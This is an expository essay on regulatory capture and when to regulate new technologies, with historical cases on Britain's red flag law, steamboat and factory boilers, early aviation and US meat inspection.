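Firms can profit from a strict standard even when proving compliance costs nothing, because the standard shuts out lower-quality sellers. Leland's finding about trades that set their own standards rests on this effect. In the used-car example, the owner of a car worth $1,750 to him would gain $250 by selling under the $667 cut-off and about $850 under the $1,500 cut-off.

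### Capture that weakens the rules

In corrosive capture, firms instead weaken a rule or its enforcement. Stigler's followers have usually concluded from the evidence on entry barriers that governments should regulate less. People who worry about corrosive capture generally want stronger rules and regulators who are harder to influence.

Carpenter and Moss give banking as a plausible example. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal agencies ruled that federal law overrode state mortgage laws for the banks they supervised, which is known as preemption. Some banks could also choose the charter with the most lenient regulator. Critics of the FAA's reliance on Boeing's own staff suspect similar leniency in aviation.

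The finance professor Anat Admati, who has campaigned for safer banks since the 2008 financial crisis, thinks the rules adopted afterwards are both too complex and too weak. In her essay for Lancieri and colleagues, she argues that complexity can hide a rule's poor design and create jobs for people who move between government and industry. A long rulebook therefore doesn't show which kind of capture, if either, has occurred. It may keep out small banks while doing little to restrain large ones.

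Carpenter and Moss suspect that firms find it easier to unite against rules than to agree on new barriers. Weaker rules can cut costs for every firm in an industry, while a barrier usually hurts some existing firms as well as newcomers. Firms may also influence officials without offering them anything. The legal scholar James Kwak describes "cultural capture," in which regulators gradually adopt the industry's assumptions while believing they are serving the public.

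Corrosive capture, like the other kind, is easy to allege without proof. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a newspaper columnist called the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, a rubber stamp for BP. Moss and Carpenter describe a study by Christopher Carrigan which found that the industry did influence the agency. The study also found that much of the pressure to favour drilling came from voters and from the legislators who had given the agency potentially conflicting goals, so that pressure would have remained without the industry's influence.

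### How much harm capture does

If capture is a matter of degree, finding some of it is not enough to decide what to do about a rule. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the rule than with no rule, and strong if the public would be better off with no rule or a complete replacement.

Suppose a rule prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $60 million, so the public gains $40 million. If incumbents persuade officials to add pointless requirements that cost the public another $15 million, the capture is weak, because the public still gains $25 million. The public would benefit from removing the additions but would lose if Congress repealed the whole rule. If the additions cost $50 million instead, the capture is strong and the public loses $10 million a year.

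Whether capture is strong or weak depends on how much good the rule still does. Officials could write a rule entirely to please an industry and the capture might still be weak, while a little influence could be enough to ruin a rule that was barely worth having. When strong capture is corrosive, meaning that it weakens regulation, repeal may give the industry exactly what it wants, and the remedy may be a new agency. The US government replaced the Minerals Management Service after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and France replaced its drug regulator after the Mediator scandal.

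Moss and Carpenter judge that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. They rely partly on the case studies in their own volume, which found limits on industry influence at every agency examined. Those studies are mostly American and too few to establish how often strong capture occurs, but they show that it isn't inevitable.

### What it takes to prove capture

In a 1975 note, Stigler wrote that a law's "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter and Moss consider this a serious mistake. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some.

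Some scholars want critics to do three things before claiming capture. Critics should first say what policy would serve the public, in enough detail for others to dispute it. They should then show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they should show that the industry deliberately worked for the change, and that its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it.

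The truck-weight equation fails as evidence from the start because Stigler had no independent estimate of how heavy a truck each state should have allowed. The Texas and Louisiana limits are stronger evidence. Stigler called the railways' part in such rules "incontrovertible", but he did not describe what they had done. The case against the Civil Aeronautics Board falls short mainly on the third kind of evidence.

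Historians have often cited an 1892 letter as proof that even the first national regulators were captured. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to see things as the railways did. He advised the railways "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter is one interested observer's prediction and doesn't show what the commission went on to do. The letter is good evidence of what Olney wanted, and it fits corrosive capture better than Stigler's kind, since the main benefit he described was weak supervision.

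In 1987, Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found statistical evidence that federal rules on workplace safety and pollution had hit wages and profits harder at small firms and in Southern industries, which they called "predation by regulation". They argued that these effects were not accidental, because agencies had enforced the rules unevenly in ways that made the differences worse, and Congress had shown little interest in reform even as evidence of the agencies' inefficiency grew. Uneven enforcement is better evidence of industry influence than uneven costs, because officials choose where to enforce. But it doesn't show that large firms asked for it, and inspectors may have had other reasons. In Carpenter's model of drug approval, large firms come out ahead without influencing anybody, so a difference between large and small firms is not enough to show that influence.

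Some well-known cases of regulatory capture weaken when researchers check them. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers attributed this to the influence of existing stations that wanted to limit competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the records and found no sign that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had supported the decision too, because it kept costs down and protected reception on existing sets.

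Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss some real capture, since firms rarely write down that they are working against the public, but they think over-diagnosis is currently the more common error. Their high standard seems right for a historian deciding what happened in 1927, but a legislator has to vote on a proposed rule before its effects are on record, and will need to act on weaker evidence, such as who drafted the text and whether it leaves out cheaper ways to comply.

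### Resisting a rule, then running it

As a doctoral student, Peltzman found that deposit insurance had kept many new banks out of the market. Stigler, who still believed that regulation had little effect, told him to come back in six months "with the right answer", according to the blog Conversable Economist. Peltzman never found a different answer, and Stigler relied on the result in his 1971 article. Peltzman came to think that Stigler had overstated a good idea.

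Looking back after fifty years, Peltzman distinguished how a regulation begins from how officials run it. Industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, as they did with the consumer laws of the early twentieth century and the environmental laws of the 1970s. Carpenter adds that the established drug companies fought the laws of 1938 and 1962 "tooth and nail", although they were the firms most likely to benefit from them. But once a rule exists, Peltzman argues, the industry usually has a prominent part in how it works, because its firms deal with the regulator every week and most of the public has stopped paying attention.

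On this account, an industry may come to influence even a rule it once opposed. Firms, lawyers and unions that have learned to work with a rule may later defend it against repeal. Peltzman calls this the grip of the status quo. Yandle thought that an outside shock is usually needed to loosen that grip, such as the microwave and satellite links that let new companies compete with AT&T's telephone network and made its protected monopoly worth less, even to AT&T.

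## The case for selling first and correcting later

Many critics would oppose requiring approval before sale for most new technologies even if no company lobbied regulators. They think an honest and capable official can do harm by acting too early. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, defends an alternative called permissionless innovation, in which people may build and sell new things without asking first and the law deals with harms as they appear.

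According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Adam Thierer would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he also urged Congress to write a national framework for AI promptly. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson proposes no new statute. He argues that the existing law of injury, contract, fraud and crime can handle most of what new technologies do, and that legal change in response to them should be "rare, modest, and general".

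### What people learn only from use

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central office could plan an economy well, because millions of people each hold a small part of the necessary facts. Dickinson applies this argument to new technology, writing that regulators have to guess where an invention is heading and end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized".

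Early motor racing shows how quickly people can learn by using a machine. *An American and European Technological Difference* (Foreman-Peck, 2019) reports that in June 1895 nine cars finished a 744-mile French road race at an average of 11.8 miles per hour. Four years later, eleven finished one almost twice as long at 26.5 miles per hour.

Hayek was arguing against officials who would decide what everybody should produce, and a safety regulator has a much narrower job. It can make a manufacturer test whether a car can stop without knowing what kind of car people will want in ten years. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger against rules that prescribe a design than against rules that require a test, though it does apply to tests when nobody yet knows what to test for.

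### Standards that freeze a design

In 1900 American factories made 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 cars with internal combustion engines. A safety code written that year would have dealt mostly with boilers and batteries. By 1904, 86% of American-made cars had internal combustion engines. If the code had required every car maker to employ a boiler engineer, for example, it would have burdened makers of the better technology with a rule meant for the one it was replacing.

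Dickinson thinks such mistakes tend to last. American agencies must go through so many procedures to change a rule that they often issue informal guidance instead. The old rule stays in force while the technology changes.

Officials can reduce this danger by specifying a result instead of a design. A rule that a car must stop within 20 yards applies equally well to steam and petrol cars. Markets can also freeze a design without help from government. Some economists think the petrol engine won through a lucky early lead that mass production made permanent. Foreman-Peck disagrees and credits rapid improvement in Europe.

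### Losses that leave no record

Economists can estimate the losses from delay in medicine because drug companies' applications leave a record, but abandoned inventions leave much less evidence. In 1890 the English inventor Edward Butler gave up on his Petrol-cycle, an early motor vehicle. Motorcycle Timeline's *1890-1899* quotes him as saying that the authorities did not countenance its use on the roads, and that "I have abandoned in consequence any further development of it". The site's writer believes Butler would have put Britain at the front of the motor industry, but he might equally have gone bankrupt. Neither supporters of permissionless innovation nor their opponents can usually prove how large a particular loss was.

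Some advocates of selling first compare whole economies. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, Thierer told a House committee that Europe had "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". The comparison is suggestive, but Europe also differs from the United States in its languages and capital markets, among other things, so it can't show how much of the gap regulation caused.

### The price of correcting mistakes

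Where a recall can limit the damage, it may be better to sell a product without waiting for a test. Suppose a fraction *p* of new products are harmful, each does damage *H* before a recall or a lawsuit stops it, and a test costs *c*, including the cost of delay. Testing every product is worthwhile only if *p* × *H* exceeds *c*. If 5% of products are harmful and a test costs $2 million, *H* would have to exceed $40 million. This assumes the test catches every harmful product. If it misses half of them, the threshold doubles to $80 million.

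The later tools can also improve with experience. Trout notes that insurers can adjust their prices and conditions as they become more confident about how likely and severe a risk is, without waiting for a legislature. Lawsuits work less well when a firm can't pay or a victim can't trace the injury to its cause. But for an ordinary product whose faults show up quickly and do little harm, the case for selling first is strong, and most countries already treat most products this way.

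### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that both sides now cite. When a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it may cause. By the time the harm is plain, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge noted that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

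People who favour waiting stress how little the commission could have known, while those who favour early rules stress how hard it later became to change cities that planners had built around cars. Trout calls modern AI a classic case of the dilemma.

The dilemma alone doesn't settle which side is right. Collingridge advised people to expect mistakes and prefer choices that are easy to reverse. That advice applies to laws as much as to technologies, since a law can be easy to pass and hard to change.

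### Britain's red flag law

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the favourite example of a rule that came too early. Its history is more complicated than the legend.

Parliament had first regulated steam engines on public roads in 1861. Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, found that their numbers then grew faster, because they had legal recognition and no longer paid discriminatory tolls. But the 1861 Act also let objectors ask the Home Secretary to ban the engines locally during the day. John Agnew writes that where a ban was in force, a steam plough could not even travel by road between fields in daylight. Lord Kinnaird, who had two engines and farms five miles apart, told the House of Lords that he would have to give the engines up, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record.

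The 1865 Act replaced the Home Secretary's power with fixed rules. Each engine needed a crew of at least three. One had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders, and signal the driver to stop if a horse took fright. The speed limit fell from ten miles per hour to four in the country, and from five to two in towns.

Later writers have often blamed the law on rival businesses. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (Marsden, 2015) describes intense lobbying by railways and horse-drawn carriage operators, and Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic* states that Parliament passed the Locomotive Acts to protect railways. In the 1865 debates, however, most of the bill's supporters wanted farmers to be able to use the engines, and its opponents thought it too lax. Hansard records that one MP tried to block it on the ground that "the greatest possible injury would result"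 from letting engines onto every kind of road. The debates don't rule out private lobbying, but they make the law look more like a compromise that engine users accepted to avoid something worse.

MPs had some reason to be cautious. The Home Secretary told the Commons that there had been fatal accidents, and the roads were full of horses. But another speaker reported that engines had run through the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without one, and that horses soon got used to them. A third argued that the owners' liability was the public's real security, and MPs added a clause preserving the right to sue. Hansard also records a long argument about how far ahead the man should walk. The Commons voted 90 to 32 to make sixty yards the maximum, but the final Act made it the minimum.

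The worst mistake was probably in the definition, which Agnew notes included any locomotive driven by steam "or any other than Animal Power". Members were thinking of farm engines weighing up to fourteen tons, but the definition also covered light petrol cars, which nobody would build for another twenty years.

Parliament was slow to correct this. By 1871 peers doubted whether the man with the flag was any use, and Hansard records one describing steam omnibuses that had run in Paris at ten miles per hour without trouble. In 1878 Parliament cut the distance in England to twenty yards and dropped the flag from the wording, but a man still had to walk in front. In 1896 a minister, Henry Chaplin, told the Commons that England was "greatly behind other countries" and that foreigners held the chief patents, according to Hansard. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* freed vehicles under three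 tons from the old restrictions, and their speed limit rose to 12 miles per hour.

Historians disagree about how much the law slowed Britain's early car industry. Foreman-Peck judges that safety laws, and then patents, repressed the industry and left much of the market to French imports. He adds that some historians agree about the effect of the locomotive laws, while others, including S. B. Saul, do not. Other plausible causes are that Britain had cheap coal and efficient steam engines, which gave engineers less reason to develop petrol ones, and that its large engineering firms mostly kept out of early car making.

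Comparisons with France and Germany give conflicting evidence about whether restrictive laws held back car makers. French law did not stop makers from testing cars on the road, and France became the centre of innovation. German officials were much less welcoming, and Berlin had only 24 registered private motor vehicles in 1900. Yet until about then the German firm Benz was the world's largest maker of petrol cars, because it could sell them abroad. So a manufacturer could overcome a hostile law at home. The red flag law almost certainly delayed motoring in Britain, but its effect on manufacturing is much less certain.

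### Harm that leaves no time for correction

Selling first works only if somebody notices the harm in time to stop it and repair the damage. A red flag law can be repealed after 31 years, and a country that wrongly went without one can pass it later, because each bolting horse does limited damage. But some technologies can do serious harm before anyone can order a recall, as when a chemical plant explodes.

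Other harms continue long after sales stop. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 to replace the dangerous gases in early refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, but scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close until the 2060s.

Restrictions on CFCs came decades too late to prevent damage to the ozone layer, but requiring approval before sale probably would not have prevented it either. A regulator in 1930 would have seen that CFCs don't burn or readily poison people, and nobody was considering their effects on the upper atmosphere. The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to test before sale only if the tests can detect that harm.

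When the possible harm is very large, the calculation also depends heavily on guesses. If a product might do $100 billion of damage, a $2 million test is worthwhile even if the chance of that damage is only 1 in 50,000. Supporters of permissionless innovation reply that nobody can distinguish a 1 in 50,000 chance from zero for a product that hardly exists, so anyone who can imagine a catastrophe could justify almost any restriction. Thierer, quoted by Dickinson, complains of policy "guided at every turn by fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios".

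That is a good reason to demand evidence of danger, but it doesn't help if the first solid evidence would be the disaster itself. Thierer makes an exception for concrete, near-term threats, so he accepts that some rules must come first. People still disagree about how concrete a threat has to be and who has to pay for finding out.

### Trials, expiry dates and triggers

Regulators have several ways to try to gather that evidence without banning a product or releasing it to everyone. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a few firms sell to a limited number of customers and monitors the results. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, but the idea is much older. In the 1896 debate, Henry Hobhouse MP wanted to keep the weight limit low and let "experiments be carried out on a small scale at first".

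Small trials are much better at finding common harms than rare ones. If a product injures 1 user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of seeing no injuries at all. Selling it to ten million people would injure about 1,000 of them. A trial can also favour the firms that take part, because they get a head start and become known to the regulator.

An expiry date makes legislators vote again if they want to keep a rule. Had the 1865 Act lapsed after ten years, its supporters would have had to defend its flag requirement in 1875. But legislators can renew a law out of habit. The Motor Car Act of 1903, which introduced driving licences and raised the speed limit, was due to expire at the end of 1906, but Parliament kept extending it until the end of 1930. Expiry dates can also end useful rules, because an industry that dislikes one only has to block its renewal.

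Legislators can instead write a duty that starts only when somebody shows a risk. This avoids burdening harmless products, but how well it works depends on what counts as showing a risk. The daytime bans of the 1860s worked in roughly this way. The Home Secretary sent each complaint to the local chief constable, and felt bound to impose a ban if the constable confirmed it. Agnew reports that in one case a Leeds newspaper doubted whether the chief constable who objected strongly to steam engines had ever seen one.

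The duty must also take effect faster than the harm spreads. If a regulator needs two years to confirm a danger and bring a rule into force, the trigger can work for a chemical that builds up in rivers over decades. It would come too late for software that reaches a hundred million users in two months, unless the legislature had already written the duty and the regulator only had to confirm the danger.

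## Did safety rules write down what careful firms already did?

Supporters of safety regulation say that good rules usually come from codification, in which careful firms learn from experience what prevents accidents and the law then makes everybody else do the same. The House of Commons instead settled by debate how far ahead the man with the red flag should walk. Officials who codify don't have to guess where a technology is heading, so many of the objections to early rules don't apply to them. The histories of steamboats, factory boilers, aircraft and meat in the United States fit this account to different degrees.

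### Steamboats

Exploding steamboats killed some 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848, according to an estimate by the historian Louis Hunter cited in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Most of the boilers burst at or near a dock. Crews kept up steam while passengers boarded, but the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. As the water level fell, the fire heated bare metal until it weakened.

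Steamboat owners had begun to make their boilers safer before Congress required it in 1852. In the years just before the law, many installed a separate pump, which rivermen called the "doctor," that kept supplying the boilers with water at the dock. Builders also replaced cast iron with wrought iron at the ends of the boiler, and glass water gauges that steam didn't cloud became practical around 1850.

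The government had helped by paying for research. After the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the Treasury funded experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. The researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. Few people read their report until the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of long extracts from it in 1849.

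The U.S. Congress first legislated on steamboat boilers in 1838, less than three months after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The Act barred anyone with an interest in making engines or boilers from serving as an inspector, but it gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler. Their only income was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, yet few victims sued, partly because owners often had too little money to be worth suing.

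Stein (1992) notes in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* that in 1852 Congress created a much stricter system for passenger boats, under nine supervising inspectors. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which was capped at 110 pounds per square inch. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Boats needed an adequate supply of feed water and a safety valve in a locked case, so the crew couldn't tamper with it. The feed-water rule required what the better boats already did. The pressure test was a bigger change, because inspectors had often only looked at the boiler.

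Shipowners on the east coast tended to oppose the new law, but western owners wanted a new system, partly because the government would pay for the inspections. They also pushed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have stopped owners from undercutting one another by hiring unqualified men, much as a law requiring a safety valve protects a careful heater maker from a cheaper rival. The owners also persuaded Congress to drop the presumption that an explosion proved negligence.

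Langlois and colleagues estimated how many miles passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year, and used this to estimate how the risk changed. Averages of their yearly figures show a large fall in risk before the 1852 Act and another after it.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1843–52 | 9 | 89 |
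| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 28 |

The 1838 Act had no measurable effect. To judge the 1852 Act, the economists projected the earlier trend forward and got an average of about 6.4 explosions per billion person-miles for 1853–60, nearly three times the actual rate. By that estimate, the Act accounts for about three-fifths of the improvement since the previous decade, but only about a tenth of the improvement since the 1820s. Better equipment and management probably explain most of the rest.

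The doctor pump was spreading just as the Act took effect, so the projection may credit the Act with some of the pump's effect. But when the economists moved the break in the trend to 1848 or 1850, it was no longer statistically significant, which supports the idea that the law itself made a difference. They also suggest that federal research may have saved more lives than federal rules, though they did not measure its effect. In his 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power", the historian John G. Burke described an unregulated system that failed until Congress stepped in. The figures show that the strict law worked, but also that boats were getting much safer without it.

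The industry kept growing under the new rules. The western fleet's tonnage rose by 29% between 1852 and 1860, and the share of boats with a single owner was higher in 1860 than in 1840.

The system could still fail badly. On 27 April 1865, three of the four boilers on the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, killing more than 1,500 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. Steamboats had been subject to federal inspection for years, and an inspector had passed the *Sultana* about two weeks earlier, although *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, attributes the period's unsafe boilers to a near absence of inspections. At Vicksburg, a mechanic hurriedly patched a leaking boiler. The boat's legal limit of 376 passengers was sensible, but nobody there enforced it against the army, whose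 officers then put several times that number on board. The government was paying the boat's owners for each of these passengers. Nobody established the cause of the explosion.

### Factory boilers

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers on land. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in March 1881 that 170 boilers had exploded in the United States the year before, killing 259 people. Deaths rose as factories multiplied. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history of California's boiler rules by Cook, one of the state's safety engineers, reports that by the early 1900s, 300 to 400 boilers exploded violently each year, killing 400 to 500 people.

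An insurance company developed much of the good practice in boiler safety. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered and refused to insure dangerous ones. By 1920 its inspectors had looked inside boilers 3.8 million times and condemned nearly 30,000 of them. In 1888 the company drew up standards for building boilers, and the boiler makers' trade association adopted them a year later, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

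Even good inspections missed some faults. Farm Collector reprints a trade journal's report on a well-made, well-kept boiler that exploded within five minutes of a Hartford inspector's arrival, killing him. Many boilers had riveted seams where one plate overlapped the next, and inspectors couldn't see cracks that formed under the overlap.

In March 1905, an old boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The factory was using it during maintenance on a newer one. Massachusetts responded by creating a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. The board's members were the state's chief inspector and representatives of boiler makers, boiler users, insurers and operating engineers. Ohio drafted its own law in 1911, a year after an explosion at a tin-plate works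 in Canton killed at least 15 people.

Edward Meier, president of both ASME and a boiler company, proposed a national code in the same year. The chairman of the code committee had served on the Massachusetts board. Brennan lists the other members as two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer, two professors and a mechanical engineer. None of them represented a company that simply used boilers. ASME published the code in 1915.

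Some manufacturers objected to the ASME boiler code's limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted different inspection requirements for their locomotives. The most vehement critic was John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in making boilers, who accused ASME in 1914 of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company. Small makers in the West feared that eastern firms would dominate the market.

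In California, the western makers' fears seem to have been mistaken. Cook reports that after the state adopted the code, its largest boiler maker built more boilers in three years than in the previous ten, and built them 30% more cheaply. Wartime demand may explain some of the extra output, but it doesn't easily explain the lower cost. A more likely reason is that the code replaced a patchwork of state rules. One boiler of the time carried the stamps of 22 jurisdictions. Although established firms had helped to write the code, it lowered a barrier between markets by letting manufacturers sell the same boiler almost anywhere.

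California's own rules show why relying on industry expertise can be awkward. The state formed committees in San Francisco and Los Angeles with members from unions, boiler makers, users and local government. The insurer Hartford had a seat on both, and the committees agreed that an insurer's inspection could replace the state's. This saved California the cost of many inspections and also gave factory owners a reason to buy insurance.

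The committees let owners keep using existing boilers, so they did not have to replace everything at once. But old boilers had to run at lower pressure, which reduced their power. The committees set a safety factor, the pressure that would burst a boiler divided by its maximum operating pressure. For boilers with overlapping seams, the factor rose from 4.5 when new to 5.5 after 20 years. A boiler that would burst at 550 pounds per square inch could run at about 122 pounds when new but only 100 after 20 years.

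Boiler explosions became rare over the following decades, but the code was only part of the reason. Before 1900, steel had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums and stronger joints had come into use. Manufacturers introduced welded drums, X-ray examination and reliable flame controls in the 1930s. Many factories also stopped running boilers for power once they could buy electricity.

Rules alone did not guarantee good inspection. In December 1910, two years after Massachusetts published its rules, a boiler explosion at an ice company near Pittsfield killed 17 people, according to US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company*, and critics accused state inspectors of protecting the owners. Better evidence comes from the railways, where federal inspectors began checking locomotives in 1912. Aldrich's *Running Out of Steam* (2007) concluded that the inspectors sharply reduced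 defects through the 1920s, though at a high cost, and that progress stalled after 1932.

*The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) shows that boiler explosions on land in Britain led to inquiries and repeated calls for action, but not to regular state inspection. British owners relied on insurers and on an association of steam users in Manchester. Private inspection can therefore work without a legal duty, but it reaches only the owners who want it. In America, 27 years passed between Hartford's standards and the national code, and boiler explosions were still killing hundreds of people a year near the end of that time.

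### Aircraft

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 is the clearest example of an industry asking for safety rules. After the First World War, the US army sold off training planes for a few hundred dollars each, and anyone could fly one for a living without a licence. In 1924, travelling stunt pilots flew only about 13,500 miles per death.

In the mid-1920s, pilots on the government's air mail service flew several hundred thousand miles for each death, which showed what careful practice could achieve. The Post Office required its pilots to have flying experience and regular medical examinations. Its mechanics worked through a long checklist after each trip and overhauled engines on a fixed schedule.

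Manufacturers and the first airlines wanted the federal government to impose similar discipline on everybody. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, said aviation was the only industry he knew of that wanted the government to regulate it. The companies believed that crashes by careless pilots frightened passengers, investors and insurers away from the whole industry. States had also begun to pass conflicting laws, and only the federal government was likely to pay for a national network of beacons and landing fields.

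The companies also had a commercial reason to want the law. Few people would pay thousands of dollars for a new aircraft while they could buy a war-surplus one so cheaply. A certificate of airworthiness would be fairly easy to get for a new design but difficult for an ageing trainer. Manufacturers could sincerely believe that the old planes were dangerous and still expect to profit from their disappearance.

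The main opponents were legislators who worried about the rights of states and private flyers. Several bills failed before Congress settled on a compromise. The Act required licences for pilots and aircraft in interstate commerce, but left flights within a single state largely to state law. William MacCracken, the first official in charge, sent drafts of the detailed rules to manufacturers, airlines and insurers for comment. The government issued its first type certificate, for a Buhl biplane, in March 1927.

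The passenger death rate on scheduled airlines fell by roughly nine-tenths during the 1930s. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the licences, because airlines were also buying all-metal aircraft and the government was building lighted airways and radio beacons under the same Act. The number of manufacturers is also poor evidence of the licences' effect, since it rose in the boom after Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight in 1927 and then fell in the Depression. The Act did not limit the number of airlines or manufacturers. Control over routes and fares came with the Civil Aeronautics Board.

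### Meat

Historians disagree about whether meat inspection was necessary. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease people catch from worms in undercooked meat. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million a year later.

*The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) traces the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 partly to economic fears. Local slaughterhouses were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago, and farmers worried about having only a few large buyers for their animals. Libecap found no evidence of a major health problem with beef at the time, according to a passage quoted in Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*. *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2004) argues that federal food-safety rules arose from genuine health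 concerns. It shows that tuberculosis in cattle was a serious and growing threat to people by 1900, and that one unscrupulous dealer exposed thousands of dairy herds and families to it. The two accounts are compatible, since people could catch the disease from milk even if most beef was safe.

The big Chicago packers, chiefly Armour, Swift and Morris, were ahead of most local butchers in some ways. In *Playing the Defense*, Newman (2024) credits them with refrigerated rail cars, better sewers, and brick pens instead of wooden ones. But they also sold meat from diseased animals, reasoning that cooking made it safe, and in the 1890s they secretly sold carcasses that federal inspectors had condemned. In 1906 two investigators for President Theodore Roosevelt reported rotten wooden tables and workers spitting on floors where meat lay. Newman thinks the pair told Roosevelt what he wanted to hear,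 and notes that the Agriculture Department's own report was milder. Either way, the industry had no agreed standard of cleanliness for Congress to copy.

The packers did want the government's stamp. An Armour representative later described inspection as a guarantee that the company's meat carried no disease. In 1890 the packers objected to a plan to inspect exports at the port, and a lobbyist persuaded Congress to move inspection to Chicago. The 1891 Act required inspection of exports, offered it for meat sold between states, and had taxpayers pay for it. Several countries lifted their bans, and exports recovered from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900.

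Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906), set in the Chicago stockyards, then caused a public outcry. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed compulsory inspection of all meat in interstate trade, funded by fees on the packers, and sanitary rules set by the Agriculture Department. The packers accepted inspection but fought the fees. Two of their allies, who controlled the House agriculture committee, worked with executives from Swift and Morris on a replacement bill that put the cost back on taxpayers, and the Senate gave way. Congress also dropped Beveridge's requirement to print the date on cans.

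In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the big packers had lobbied vigorously for both laws to create a cartel that the government would enforce. Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, agrees that the laws favoured the packers at the public's expense, but concludes that they never actively lobbied for a cartel. Instead, when ranchers, reformers and foreign governments repeatedly proposed measures that would have hurt the packers, the packers rewrote them to suit themselves. Newman's conclusion is considerably weaker than Kolko's, although he had good reason to support Kolko's claim. It also fits Libecap's evidence that the pressure for the 1891 Act came largely from the packers' smaller competitors.

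The 1906 Act did burden small firms. If the Agriculture Department judged a plant too small to justify an inspector, the plant had to stop selling across state lines. Others had to rebuild or buy separate machinery for pure and mixed lard. According to industry figures cited by Newman, the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. This may overstate the damage, since he also reports that the department increased the number of plants it inspected, and firms could leave interstate trade and keep operating within their own state. If the law gave the Chicago packers an advantage, it lasted about a decade. Their share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, then dropped to 58% by 1929 as refrigerated trucks moved slaughtering closer to the farms.

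The effect on health is harder to measure. In *Arresting Contagion*, Olmstead and Rhode credit federal control of animal disease with making America a world leader in the field. But Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, call the book "unabashedly upbeat" about regulation. The government's campaign against cattle tuberculosis in the 1920s and 1930s removed infected animals from farms before they reached packing plants. Newman accepts that federal rules improved the quality of meat, but argues that home freezers and more local slaughterhouses would have reduced the danger without those rules.

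The packers worked to change the 1906 bill and succeeded, but it is less clear that taxpayer funding harmed the public. Steamboat inspectors who lived on owners' fees had done a poor job under the 1838 Act, although a fee paid to the government would have been less corrupting than one paid straight to the inspector. The final 1906 Act was much stricter than the 1891 law, so if this was capture, it was probably the weak kind.

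### What codification does

A careful firm already does what the law requires, so codification costs it little more than the paperwork. By Salop and Scheffman's reasoning, almost any rise in the market price then increases the firm's profit. Fishback (2005), in *The Irony of Reform*, applies this to workplace safety laws between 1869 and 1930. He argues that large employers could raise their rivals' costs without raising their own by lobbying for rules that codified their own practices.

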